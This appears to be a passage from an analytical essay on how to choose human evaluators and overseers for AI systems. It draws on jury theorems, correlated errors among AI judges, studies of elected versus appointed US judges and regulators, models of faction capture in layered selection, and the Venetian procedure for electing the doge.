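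Good selection can still reduce accuracy if the pool is already competent. If competence ran from 0.5 to 0.8 instead, a majority vote of all 45 people would be right about 98% of the time. Nine representatives, each the best of five, would have an expected competence of 0.75, but their majority would be right only 95% of the time because their higher competence would not make up for the 36 lost votes.

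An organiser who cannot afford 45 judges, as is usually the case for AI companies, could pick nine people at random from this stronger pool. Those nine would be right 83% of the time, so picking the best of each five would be a clear improvement.

### How large the groups should be

Larger groups produce better representatives but fewer of them. The table shows the results when every group picks its best member, both for the weaker pool, with competence between 0.3 and 0.6, and for a pool nine times as large.

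| Group size | Representative's expected competence | Right, 45 people | Right, 405 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.525 | 58% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.550 | 62% | 82% |
| 9 | 0.570 | 63% | 83% |
| 15 | 0.581 | 62% | 80% |
| 45 | 0.593 | 59% | 72% |

Groups of nine do best in both columns. Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that, when the cost of voting does not depend on the number of representatives, the best group size never exceeds a fixed limit, however large the population is. Their proof assumes that some group size yields representatives with competence above one half and that competence does not approach perfection too quickly as groups grow.

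The reason is that accuracy depends roughly on a representative's advantage over guessing multiplied by the square root of the number of representatives. Moving from groups of nine to groups of 45 raises the advantage by about a third, from 0.14 to 0.187, but it leaves only a fifth as many representatives, which cuts the square root by more than half. Competence cannot exceed 0.6 in this pool, so each increase in group size adds less than the last, while the number of representatives keeps falling. In a very large population, the best group size here would be about seven.

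The number of representatives should therefore grow with the population. Magdon-Ismail and Xia apply this to the US House of Representatives, assuming 235 million voters with competence between 0.45 and 0.52. A direct vote would give the wrong answer, while the present 435 members would be about 20% less accurate than the best possible arrangement. Doubling the House would raise accuracy to 88%, and a House five times as large would be close to the best. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how competence is distributed among voters. The calculation also assumes that each district of about half a million voters can find its most competent member, which is more plausible for a household, the example they give.

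### What happens when judges cost money

If each representative costs money, the best number is much smaller. Suppose representatives have competence 0.6 and cost £1 each, and a right verdict is worth £1,000 more than a wrong one. Adding representatives two at a time is then worth the money until there are 75. The best number rises to 167 if a right verdict is worth £10,000 more, and to 269 if it is worth £100,000 more. Each tenfold increase in the stakes adds only about 100 representatives, because each further pair improves accuracy less than the last.

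Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove a general version. If the costs grow as a power of the number of representatives, and the benefits as a power of the population, the best number of representatives grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. If larger groups can find representatives who come close enough to perfection, a fixed number is enough. An AI company whose users increase tenfold may therefore have reason to enlarge its panel of evaluators by less than tenfold.

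### How many experts to choose

Magdon-Ismail and Xia's groups can each send only one member, even if one group contains several of the best judges. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (Revel, Lin and Halpern, 2021) removes this restriction and assumes that society can identify its most competent members exactly. Even then, if competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the most accurate panel contains between about 17% and 50% of the population. The paper's simulations suggest about a quarter.

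A small example shows why a panel may need people less competent than its best member. Nine people have competences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1.

- The best person alone is right 90% of the time.
- A majority of the best three is right 90.2% of the time.
- A majority of the best five is right 85% of the time.
- A majority of all nine is right 50% of the time.

Adding two members to an odd-sized panel can change the result only when the existing members are split by one vote. The new members make the panel more accurate if they are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. The second and third best people just meet this condition, but the fourth and fifth do not. An organiser who knew everyone's competence could do better still by using the weights described earlier.

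Real legislatures are far smaller than this theory recommends. Revel and colleagues examined 240 of them and found that size grows roughly as the population to the power 0.36, so a country with 1,000 times as many people has about 12 times as many members. A small body can still beat a vote of everyone if the average person does no better than chance but the members do better. It can also do so if the average person is right only slightly more than half the time, provided there are enough highly competent people to choose from. For a million people, "slightly" means a fraction of a percentage point. If the average is comfortably above one half, both methods are almost always right.

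The researchers do not recommend parliaments with millions of members. They note that cost, legitimacy and representativeness matter too, and that the gain from having exactly the best size may be small. For AI, their result is mainly an argument against relying on one or two outstanding evaluators when more good ones are available at little cost.

### What the selectors must be able to do

At a minimum, the selectors must be able to find evaluators who are right more often than not. Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that representatives can become reliably accurate as the population grows only if some group size gives them an expected competence above one half. In the pool with competence between 0.3 and 0.6, groups of two that pick their better member get an expected competence of exactly 0.5, so groups need at least three people. If nobody in the pool were better than a guesser, no way of choosing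 among them would raise expected competence above one half.

Selectors can make some mistakes. Suppose each group of five in that pool picks its best member with some probability and otherwise picks at random. The representatives' average competence exceeds 0.5 only if groups find their best member more than half the time.

The condition is stricter if everyone in the pool could judge instead and the average person is already better than a guesser. To make up for the lost votes, choosing from groups of *K* then has to raise the advantage over guessing by a factor of more than about √*K*, which means more than doubling it for groups of five. In the stronger pool above, the best of five had an advantage of 0.5 against an average of 0.3, which was not enough.

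In layered selection, the members of the intermediate body need to recognise good evaluators, even if they would not be good evaluators themselves. Suppose either voters or a committee must choose nine evaluators, each from five candidates in the weaker pool. Voters identify the best candidate 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random, while a good committee identifies the best one 80% of the time. The voters' nine evaluators would be right 45% of the time, and the committee's nine would be right 57% of the time.

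The comparison also depends on how likely voters are to get a good committee. If a bad committee picks evaluators at random, those evaluators are right 38% of the time, and the extra layer makes verdicts more accurate if the chance of a good committee is above about 37%. If a bad committee picks the worst candidates, perhaps because a faction controls it, its evaluators are right only 17% of the time, and the chance of a good committee must be above about 69%. An extra layer therefore helps if its members are better than the voters at recognising competence, and if the voters can recognise such people often enough to offset the damage from bad members.

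A representative who is good on one question may be poor on another. In an example from Magdon-Ismail and Xia, some people are right two-thirds of the time on the first issue and one-third on the second, and the rest are the reverse. Any single panel has an average competence of one half or less on at least one issue. Choosing the people with the highest total competence doesn't help, because everyone has the same total, but a separate panel for each issue would have an average competence of two-thirds on its own issue. This supports choosing different evaluators to check a chatbot's chemistry and its tendency to deceive, if few people are good at both.

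### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

All the calculations so far assume independent errors, but evaluators' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that shared evidence, shared training and even the heat of a room can push several people towards the same error. Secret ballots prevent evaluators from copying each other, but the same document can still mislead them all.

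For example, suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of relying on the same published test result, which is right 60% of the time. Otherwise, the evaluator runs their own test, which is right 80% of the time. On average, each evaluator is right 68% of the time.

| Panel | Verdict is right |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 68.0% |
| Three evaluators | 68.6% |
| Nine evaluators, direct count | 65.0% |
| Nine evaluators, three groups of three | 65.8% |
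| A very large panel | 60.0% |

In a very large panel, those who rely on the published result always form a majority, so the panel is right only when that result is right, whatever the independent tests show. Grouping the nine evaluators helps a little because it makes them behave like a smaller panel. Kao and Couzin give the same explanation for why grouping helps when information is correlated. But a panel of three is more accurate than a panel of nine, grouped or not. An organiser worried about shared errors should therefore first consider using fewer evaluators or giving them different evidence.

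The same problem limits the jury theorem's conclusion. The encyclopedia argues that larger groups can plausibly become more reliable, but not infallible, because some questions come with evidence that misleads most people. On those questions, a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority less accurate. A selector could help by finding specialists who check the misleading evidence for themselves.

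Measurements of AI judges suggest how strong shared errors can be. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, used 21 configurations of AI judges and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r*, the average correlation between the judges' errors, was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for an existing one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used a simulation to separate shared errors from shared difficulty. It compared a panel's actual accuracy with the accuracy judges would achieve on equally difficult questions if they made the same kinds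 of errors independently.

These correlations come from AI judges, and those among human evaluators may differ. But if nine human representatives had a correlation of 0.36, they would be worth about 2.3 independent votes. Three independent representatives with competence 0.55 are right only 57% of the time, compared with 62% for nine, so much of the gain from careful selection would not be achieved in practice.

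Unanimity is also less reassuring when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers, each with a 70% chance of being right. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variables that determined their answers, all 14 were wrong on about one in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 70.

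According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), correlated errors can reverse the advantage of a majority. A single committee could create such correlations by choosing people who think as it does. Nine separate groups might choose more varied evaluators, even if each group were slightly worse at recognising talent. A committee could reduce the risk by seeking people who use different methods and by comparing candidates' past errors as well as their overall accuracy.

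### Questions without a correct answer

None of these models can show whether another layer improves a verdict on a question that has no correct answer. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. It is meaningless to say that experts would be "more accurate" about how warm a chatbot should sound unless someone first specifies what they should be accurate about.

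An organiser who wants to know what the public thinks is asking a factual question, but another layer of selection can distort the answer. Suppose 60% of people find a reply offensive, and random groups of five each choose a representative who shares the view of the group's majority. About 68% of the representatives will then find the reply offensive, rising to about 91% with groups of 45. The representatives would correctly show which side is larger but greatly exaggerate its lead. If people were instead drawn directly at random, on average 60% of them would find the reply offensive.

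If the panel has authority over the chatbot's behaviour, there may be no correct verdict for it to reach. Grouped counting could then let 25 people impose their preference on the other 56, as in the example with 81 voters, and greater competence could not justify that result. Whether to add a layer would be a question of fairness, like which voting rule to use.

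## Evidence from elected and appointed judges, regulators and senators

An extra layer of selection helps only if the selectors can recognise competence, and no theorem can show whether real selectors do. Some of the best evidence comes from the United States, where some states elect the same kinds of judges and regulators that others appoint. Americans have argued about these methods since they drafted their constitution.

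### The case for a small body of selectors

Under the US constitution of 1787, a temporary body of electors chose the president and state legislatures chose the senators, so voters chose neither directly. Three politicians defended this plan in the Federalist Papers, a series of newspaper essays published under the shared pen name Publius.

John Jay argued in *The Federalist 64* (1788) that partisans in popular elections exploit voters' inattention, ignorance, hopes and fears, so a small share of the electorate often decides who wins. He expected select assemblies to consist of better-informed citizens, who would look closely at candidates' abilities and character. He also defended the minimum ages of 35 for presidents and 30 for senators, because older candidates have a record to judge, which makes selectors less likely to be misled by someone who only seems brilliant.

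Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius in *The Federalist 68*, agreed that a small group would have the information and judgement to assess candidates. He worried more than Jay about corruption, especially by foreign powers. The electors would therefore serve for only one decision, which left little time to bribe them. They would meet separately in their own states, and nobody who held federal office could be an elector.

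Hamilton's reasoning applies better to the electors than to the legislatures that chose senators. A legislature is a standing body, so a candidate has years to win over its members. But even the electors did not work as he had hoped, because they soon became party loyalists who had promised their votes in advance, so they had little to deliberate about.

### Distance, bargaining and corruption

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, objected to the distance between voters and officials. One anonymous writer complained that the plan took the choice of president from the people and gave it to a few individuals, according to Wikipedia's *Federalist No. 68*. Another, who wrote as Cato, thought treaties were too important to leave to the president and the Senate, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Senate*.

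Later reformers complained more about what happened inside the state legislatures that chose senators. Legislators could trade a seat for favours or sell their votes, and some legislatures argued for so long that seats stayed empty. Delaware had no senators from 1901 to 1903. In 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment guaranteed popular Senate elections in every state, as the University of Louisville's *On Elections* explains.

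The switch to direct election of senators in 1913 provides limited evidence about the effects of direct election. It applied to the whole country, so comparing senators before and after 1913 also captures the effects of other changes in those years, including the First World War and votes for women. The shift was also gradual, because many states had already begun to hold popular votes that their legislators promised to respect. Comparing states that use different methods at the same time avoids some of these problems.

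### Elected and appointed utility regulators

In most states, politicians appoint the regulators who set electricity prices, but in some, voters elect them. The number of states that elected them fell from 14 in 1960 to 11 in 1997.

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why electing regulators might lead to different results from having politicians appoint them, even though those politicians also need consumers' votes. A vote for a governor is a vote on many issues at once. Suppose that 90 of 100 voters want cheaper electricity but choose a governor for her views on taxes and schools. The other ten own shares in the power company and vote on electricity prices alone. A candidate for governor who promises to appoint a regulator friendly to the company may gain those ten votes and lose none. In a separate election for regulator, the 90 would easily outvote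 the ten.

This is an argument against letting politicians with many other duties choose regulators, but not against letting voters elect a body solely to choose them, like Hamilton's electors for the president.

To test the idea, Besley and Coate compared electricity prices between 1960 and 1997 in about 40 states that never changed how they chose regulators. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002), a survey of the research, summarises the results. Households paid about $60 a year less (at 1992 prices) in states with elected regulators, after allowing for costs and for differences in population and economy. Those states were also less likely to pass changes in costs on to customers.

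The main weakness of this conclusion is that states chose for themselves whether to elect or appoint regulators. A state whose voters care a lot about cheap electricity may both elect its regulators and keep prices low for other reasons. The states in the comparison never switched methods, so it cannot show how switching affects prices. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, found that states were more likely to elect regulators where utilities ran less risk of losing the value of past investments. His results suggest that the effect of electing regulators may disappear once the analysis accounts for how states choose, though estimates of this kind do not all agree.

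Evidence from other industries is mostly consistent with Besley and Coate's. Telephone rates in 1985 were lower in states with elected regulators. When California voted to elect its insurance commissioner rather than appoint one, the market value of life insurers doing business there fell sharply, which suggests that investors expected lower profits. However, the economist Kenneth Costello reviewed the earliest studies in 1984 and concluded that how regulators were chosen probably made little difference to the average customer.

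Lower prices may also make service less reliable. Besley and Coate found more power cuts in states with elected regulators, which could mean that utilities there invested less in their networks. Besley describes an old fear that once a company has built a plant it cannot move, a regulator who wants to be popular can force prices down, making the company hesitate to build another. Voters see lower bills immediately, but it takes years for them to notice that power lines have been neglected.

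### Elected and appointed judges

State supreme courts offer more ways to measure performance, because judges explain their decisions in written opinions, which later courts can cite. *Professionals or Politicians* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2007) studied 408 judges on the highest courts of all 50 states from 1998 to 2000, and grouped the states by how they select judges. In the first group, judges run for election as members of a party. In the second, they run without a party label on the ballot. In the third, a merit commission proposes candidates, the governor appoints one, and voters later decide whether the judge stays. In the fourth, the governor or the legislature appoints judges, often with the help of a commission, and voters don't decide whether they stay.

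| How the state chooses judges | Opinions per judge per year | Outside citations per majority opinion | Outside citations per judge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | 31.3 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
| Nonpartisan election | 27.5 | 0.71 | 11.3 |
| Merit commission | 23.6 | 0.77 | 14.0 |
| Appointment | 20.9 | 0.87 | 15.0 |

Judges elected on a party label wrote 50% more opinions than appointed judges, but their majority opinions each received far fewer outside citations. These are citations by courts that had no obligation to follow the opinion, so they are a rough sign that other judges found it useful.

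Choi and colleagues conclude that the extra quantity makes up for the lower quality, but in the table appointed judges collected about a third more citations a year. This gap reverses only after the researchers adjust for differences between states and judges, such as population, salaries and experience, so the conclusion depends on whether those adjustments are right. The extra opinions also did less for litigants than one would expect from the totals. Partisan-elected judges wrote 10.4 more opinions a year than appointed judges, but only 2.7 of these were majority opinions, which decide cases, and five were dissents.

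The researchers offer two explanations for the pattern. The first is that voters can count opinions but cannot easily assess them, so judges who face re-election focus on quantity. One Texas judge's campaign website ranked him first in the state for output. The researchers prefer the second explanation, that elections attract politicians while appointments attract professionals. Elected judges had more often studied in their own state and at lower-ranked law schools than appointed judges, and they gave more money to political campaigns.

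Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum tried to measure judges' mistakes in *To Elect or to Appoint?* (2013). They analysed almost 6,000 state supreme court rulings on criminal cases from 1995 to 1998, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Appointed judges more effective, U. research finds* (2013). They concluded that justices whom voters could not influence had better information, changed their initial views more often and made fewer mistakes. There is no independent record of which rulings were correct, so the researchers inferred the mistakes from a mathematical model of how justices vote together. In the model, the harsher decisions of elected justices count as a sign of bias and error, which someone who thinks those decisions were right would not accept.

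Both studies compare different states, which is risky, as Gordon (2024), a political scientist who has reviewed this research, explains. Alabama elects its judges and Massachusetts appoints them, but the two states differ in many other ways that could affect what their courts do.

### Judges on the same court

A better comparison would keep the court the same and change only how its judges are chosen. *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality* (Ash and MacLeod, 2016) comes close. Between 1947 and 1994, many states changed how they chose new supreme court judges, while sitting judges stayed on. Kansas, for example, replaced partisan elections with a merit commission in 1959, so judges chosen in both ways could serve on the same court.

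The researchers compared such colleagues in the same year. These judges worked under the same rules for keeping their jobs and largely shared a caseload, so differences between them should come from how the state had selected them. The researchers measured quality by how often later cases cited a judge's opinions favourably.

- Judges whom merit commissions had proposed did better than colleagues who had won partisan elections.
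- Judges who had won nonpartisan elections also did better than those who had won partisan ones, but part of this gap arose because they ruled on more important cases.
- Replacing nonpartisan elections with merit commissions made no measurable difference, although the estimate is imprecise.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between states, but it assumes that new judges were not already becoming better than their predecessors before the reform. If they were, the reform would get credit for a trend it did not cause. The researchers checked for such trends and for the effect of experience, and the advantage of merit selection over partisan elections remained.

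Together, the results suggest that removing party labels mattered more than adding a layer. Research by Lim and Snyder, cited by Ash and MacLeod, helps to explain why. Bar associations, the professional bodies for lawyers, publish ratings of judges. These ratings affected how people voted in nonpartisan elections, but in partisan elections voters followed the party label instead. Voters who cannot assess a judge themselves can apparently still use someone else's assessment when the ballot shows no party labels.

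### Merit commissions

A merit commission is a panel that draws up a shortlist of candidates, and someone else appoints one of them. Gordon counts 22 states where governors choose supreme court justices after receiving a commission's shortlist.

1. A commission, often of senior lawyers and retired judges, assesses the candidates and nominates a few.
2. The governor appoints one of them.
3. At the end of the judge's term, voters decide in a retention election whether the judge stays. There is no opposing candidate, so they can remove a judge but cannot choose the next one.

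Merit selection splits the power to choose judges between a commission and the governor. The commission can keep out an incompetent friend of the governor, and the governor can refuse the commission's favourite. Politics can still affect the choice through either of them. Ash and MacLeod suggest that the governor's preferences may cancel out some of the benefit of the commission's better information, which would explain why merit selection did no better than nonpartisan elections. According to Gordon, critics say that bar associations often dominate the commissions, and that lawyers' views may differ from the public's. In a deeply divided state, a commission might reproduce the division.

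About half of Kansas's judicial districts choose trial judges through nominating commissions, and the other half hold partisan elections. Judges in the commission districts had more moderate preferences, and their sentences varied less. Gordon points out that commissions could improve consistency and still leave a district with judges who do not share its values.

### The effect of the next election

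How officials keep their jobs can matter as much as how they got them. In a study that matched similar criminal cases across Kansas, judges in the partisan districts gave harsher sentences than judges in the commission districts, and their sentences became harsher as an election approached. The two groups differed little at the start of their terms. This suggests that the coming election led judges to sentence more harshly, and that partisan elections had not simply picked harsher people.

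Other states show a similar effect. In California, judges' sentences rose by around 30% on average after campaigners announced an attempt to remove another judge over a lenient sentence. Voters are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy, so a judge who wants to stay in office risks less by being too harsh than by being too lenient.

Whether harsher sentences near elections are good or bad depends partly on one's view of the right sentence. Gordon notes that someone who thinks judges are too lenient could ask for more frequent elections. Other research from Kansas found that the extra punishment near elections fell entirely on Black defendants, which is harder to defend on any view.

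The theory behind these results is an economic model of pandering, in which an official knows more than the voters and does what they mistakenly want. The temptation to pander is strongest when the official badly wants to stay in office and voters are unlikely to learn of their mistake before the next election.

### Independence from whom?

An official can depend on a party, the voters, campaign donors or the company under review, and a selection method can reduce one kind of dependence while increasing another. Critics of elections usually say that appointed officials are more independent, but this may be true for only some of these kinds of dependence.

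Choi and colleagues measured judges' independence from political parties using the share of each judge's written disagreements that were with judges of the other party. If Democrats write half of a court's majority opinions but are on the other side in two-thirds of a Republican judge's disagreements, that judge scores 1/2 − 2/3, or about −0.17. The average was slightly below zero in all four groups, and appointed judges were not clearly more independent than elected ones. Judges can also depend on whoever decides whether they stay in office. Choi and colleagues cite research by Shepherd, who found that judges of both parties tended to vote for the interests of the party that controlled this decision. The effect was larger when voters decided than when politicians did.

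For AI, independence from the party being judged matters most, but the evidence on this is thinner and mixed. Elected regulators seem to be tougher on utilities, at least on price. Elected judges award more in damages, which Tabarrok and Helland explain as a transfer from companies in other states to local voters. But some evidence suggests that judges favour their campaign donors. A company could exploit this by donating, much as it could pressure auditors whose fees it pays.

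### What could carry over to AI evaluators

Judges and regulators make binding decisions, so most of these results apply better to overseers than to annotators. None of these studies involved AI, so the following comparison is an inference from the evidence on officials.

| Outcome | What might carry over | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Selectors choose better when party labels do not distract them from ability | AI evaluators have no equivalent of bar ratings |
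| Effort | People who want to keep a job do more of the work that others can count | An organiser can check annotators' quality with gold questions |
| Responsiveness to the public | A separate election makes officials attend to an issue that a general election would bury | Few voters may take part in an election about AI testing |
| Independence from the company | Direct election may weaken a company's influence through politicians | The company could pay for candidates' campaigns |

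The effect on effort may carry over to AI most easily because it does not depend on elections. If a data vendor renews annotators' contracts based on how many comparisons they make, the annotators have the same reason to hurry as a judge who campaigns on output. An elected overseer might prefer decisions whose benefits users notice, such as a cheaper chatbot that refuses fewer requests, to safety tests that mainly prevent accidents. The power cuts in states with elected regulators are mild evidence of this risk.

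The result on party labels also suggests that selectors who sorted candidates into friends and critics of the AI industry might stop looking at their ability, as voters do with Democrats and Republicans. But selectors could not simply ignore ties to the industry, because they would still need to know who pays each candidate.

Voters would probably know less about candidates for AI evaluator than about candidates for judge, who at least have bar ratings and newspaper endorsements. A public election would need some trusted body to publish ratings, and that body would become influential. An intermediate committee could instead read candidates' past evaluations, if those exist, as Jay hoped his assemblies would do.

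Secrecy makes the problem worse. Judges publish reasons that other courts can use or reject, but an outside evaluator who sees a company's unreleased models may be unable to describe them. Voters might then never learn whether a warning was justified, and the pandering model predicts the worst behaviour in that situation. Jay thought the need for secrecy favoured small bodies, because informants would trust a president to protect them but not a large assembly. An employee who wants to report a hidden test result might feel the same way. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from noticing when a small body has become careless or too friendly with the company.

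AI also changes much faster than the law. Ash and MacLeod chose to study state judges partly because the skills of good judging barely change over decades, so the way a state selected a judge can still affect the judge's work many years later. An evaluator who tests one generation of AI models well may not test the next one well. Jay wanted officials to serve long enough to learn the job, with staggered elections so that some experienced senators always remained. The American Bar Association has proposed that judges serve a single term, lasting 15 years or until retirement age, to remove the pressure of reappointment. Single terms of two or three years with staggered starting dates would remove the same pressure on AI evaluators and keep the panel's knowledge current, but evaluators would leave soon after learning the work.

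## Preventing capture of a layered body

Short terms limit the damage that one bad evaluator can do, but they achieve little if a faction controls the selectors, who can appoint a similar replacement. The faction may not need majority support, because layered selection can turn a minority at the bottom into a majority at the top.

### How few people can control the result

Suppose 15 people form three groups of five, as in an example from Böttcher and Kernell. Each group elects one selector by majority, and the three selectors choose the evaluators by majority. Three votes are enough to elect a group's selector, and two selectors are enough to choose the evaluators, so six people can choose every evaluator if three are in one group and three in another. A direct majority vote would require eight.

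With *g* groups of *k* people, both odd numbers, the smallest winning share is

¼ × (1 + 1/*g*) × (1 + 1/*k*)

The share of votes a faction needs to control a two-tier body approaches one quarter as the groups become larger and more numerous, because the faction needs just over half the votes in just over half the groups. With a third tier, the share approaches one eighth.

| Arrangement | People | Fewest who can win | Share |
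|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 3 groups of 5 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 101 groups of 101 | 10,201 | 2,601 | 25.5% |
| Three tiers, 9 in each group | 729 | 125 | 17.1% |
| Three tiers, 101 in each group | 1,030,301 | 132,651 | 12.9% |

These figures assume that the faction's members are in exactly the right groups. If the organiser assigns the 15 people at random, a faction of six wins only 6% of the time and a faction of seven 28%. Whoever draws up the groups therefore has a lot of power, and random assignment removes most of it. But members of a random group may not know each other or the candidates, which makes it harder to recognise a good selector.

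Another protection is to fill the evaluators' places proportionally. A faction with two of the three selectors would then choose two-thirds of the evaluators instead of all of them, although that is still more than its 40% share of the people.

### Galam's model

Random groups do not help if the voting rule favours one side. The French physicist Serge Galam has studied this problem since the 1980s with a model of two parties, the incumbents and their challengers. *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (Galam, 2013) reviews and extends the model.

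1. The organiser draws people at random and puts them in groups of four.
2. Each group elects a representative by majority. If the vote is two against two, the incumbents win, on the principle that change requires a majority.
3. The representatives form new random groups of four and vote in the same way, until one person is left at the top.

If a share *p* of the people at one level support the challengers, a group elects a challenger only when three or four of its members do. The challengers' share at the next level is therefore

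*p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*)

If the challengers start with 70% support, about 26% of the groups tie, and the incumbents win all of those. The table compares this rule with settling ties by coin toss.

| Level | Challengers' share, ties go to incumbents | Challengers' share, coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 65% | 78% |
| 2 | 57% | 88% |
| 3 | 42% | 96% |
| 4 | 20% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 99.99% |

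(Galam's paper gives 66% for level 1, but the formula gives 65%.) If the challengers' share is (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, it stays the same from one level to the next. A larger share grows and a smaller one shrinks, so with enough levels the incumbents can keep power with the support of only about 23% of the people.

Five levels of this kind need 1,024 people at the bottom to choose one at the top, and few organisations have that many levels. But two levels are enough to do harm, because challengers with 55% support would win only 39% of the places at the first level and 17% at the second. The model is a warning about a rule, not a description of real elections, since its voters never change their minds and its incumbents win every tie.

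The problem is easy to fix when there are only two sides. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives groups of four the same results as groups of three, which cannot tie. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of Galam's models, mentions giving the committee's president an extra vote, but this would bring the bias back if most presidents were incumbents. Larger groups tie less often, but the bias shrinks slowly as groups grow. With groups of six, challengers with 65% support still lose in the end.

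Odd-sized groups can tie if there are three factions. Suppose two large factions have 45% support each and a small one has 10%. In a group of three with one member from each, the large factions might accept the small one's candidate to keep each other out. If they always do so, the small faction's share rises to 15% at the first level, then to 22%, 33%, 47% and 66% at the next four. A company could exploit this by sponsoring a small group that presents itself as neutral between the AI industry's supporters and its critics.

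A tie-break can be unwritten. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) applies the same model to people who discuss a question in small groups, where an unspoken prejudice can decide the question when opinion is evenly split.

### Failures that need no faction

A layered body can also go wrong when nobody is trying to capture it, because selectors may prefer people like themselves. Suppose half of all qualified candidates are engineers, and that engineers on a committee choose an engineer 80% of the time, while its other members choose engineers and non-engineers equally often. If half the committee are engineers, 65% of the people it selects will be engineers. If those people choose the next committee, the share rises to about 70%, and after further rounds it settles at about 71%. A company board that fills its own vacancies can drift in the same way.

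A second layer also gives little protection if it shares the first layer's bias. Suppose two committees check candidates for ties to AI companies, and each misses one such candidate in five. If their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. If both rely on the same public register and miss the same people, 20% get through. The second committee then costs money and makes the result look safer without improving it.

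Layers can also make it impossible to say who was responsible for a bad decision. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, treat a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever anyone else did. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none could have guaranteed a different one. The dean is responsible whatever happens, because the dean could have decided either way at the start.

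They prove that someone is responsible for every outcome only if, however events unfold, one person could at some point have settled the matter either way. That person can differ from case to case. If people lack information, that person must also have known how to bring about the opposite outcome. A board member who had the power to block a model but never saw an alarming test result might not meet this condition.

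Under this demanding definition, if five people vote unanimously for a bad evaluator, none of them is responsible, since each would have lost four to one by objecting. Most people would probably hold all five responsible together. The theorem still describes a real conflict, because someone who can settle a matter alone is also the obvious person to bribe.

One compromise is to let a named official veto anyone a committee proposes. That official is then responsible for every appointment, but nobody is responsible when the committee turns down a good candidate. The committee president's extra vote has a similar limit, since it makes the president responsible only when the other votes tie.

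### The doge of Venice

From 1268 to 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through ten rounds of alternating lotteries and votes (Molinari, 2018, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*). The process began with everyone aged 30 or over in the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs.

| Round | Method | People chosen | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
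| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Venice's lotteries kept anyone from knowing in advance which electors to bribe, and the votes let electors pick people they thought capable. No family could have two members in the same group, and nominees' relatives could not vote. Venice also isolated the voters to prevent fraud and bribery, according to the 2020 version of Molinari's paper.

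In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) calculate a faction's chances assuming that there are two factions and that each always votes together. Their figures imply the following results for a large electorate.

| Faction's share of the electorate | Chance of winning, Venetian procedure | Chance of winning, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0% |
| 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 51% | 52% | 100% |
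| 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 80% | 93% | 100% |

Someone who bribed 51% of the electorate would be certain to win a majority vote, but would have only about an even chance under the Venetian system. A 90% chance would require bribing about 77%. The drawback is that someone who bribed 40% would win one time in three, while a majority vote would give them no chance. An honest minority benefits in the same way. In the simpler two-round versions that Molinari analysed, a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly.

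The high approval thresholds also forced factions to negotiate. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that with 480 electors, a minority of 138 could block a vote at some stage more often than not. This could have led to deadlock, but no election of a doge ever stalled. Molinari writes that Genoa, a similar republic with stronger clans, had to call in an outside authority more than once to restore order.

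Even this procedure could not stop every trick. In 1423, Francesco Foscari's approvals from the final 41 electors rose from 17 in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth, which made him doge. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, which encouraged others to back Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him. This probably worked because the electors considered one candidate at a time. Venice later had the electors vote on all the candidates at once.

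The procedure did little to counter selectors' preference for people like themselves. Mowbray and Gollmann simulated electors who each had a random list of favourite candidates and at each stage chose people with similar lists. In each of three simulations, one candidate won 20% to 25% of 10,000 elections, although the random lists had given that candidate only a small advantage. The researchers see this as a useful way to find a compromise, but it also shows how much a small advantage can grow.

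Lotteries among oligarchs also could not open the office to anyone else. Of the 75 doges Venice elected this way, 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. Genoa's constitution of 1528 gave 28 groups of nobles equal representation through another mixture of lotteries and votes. Molinari simulated that system in *Much ado about nothing* and found that it was still heavily biased.

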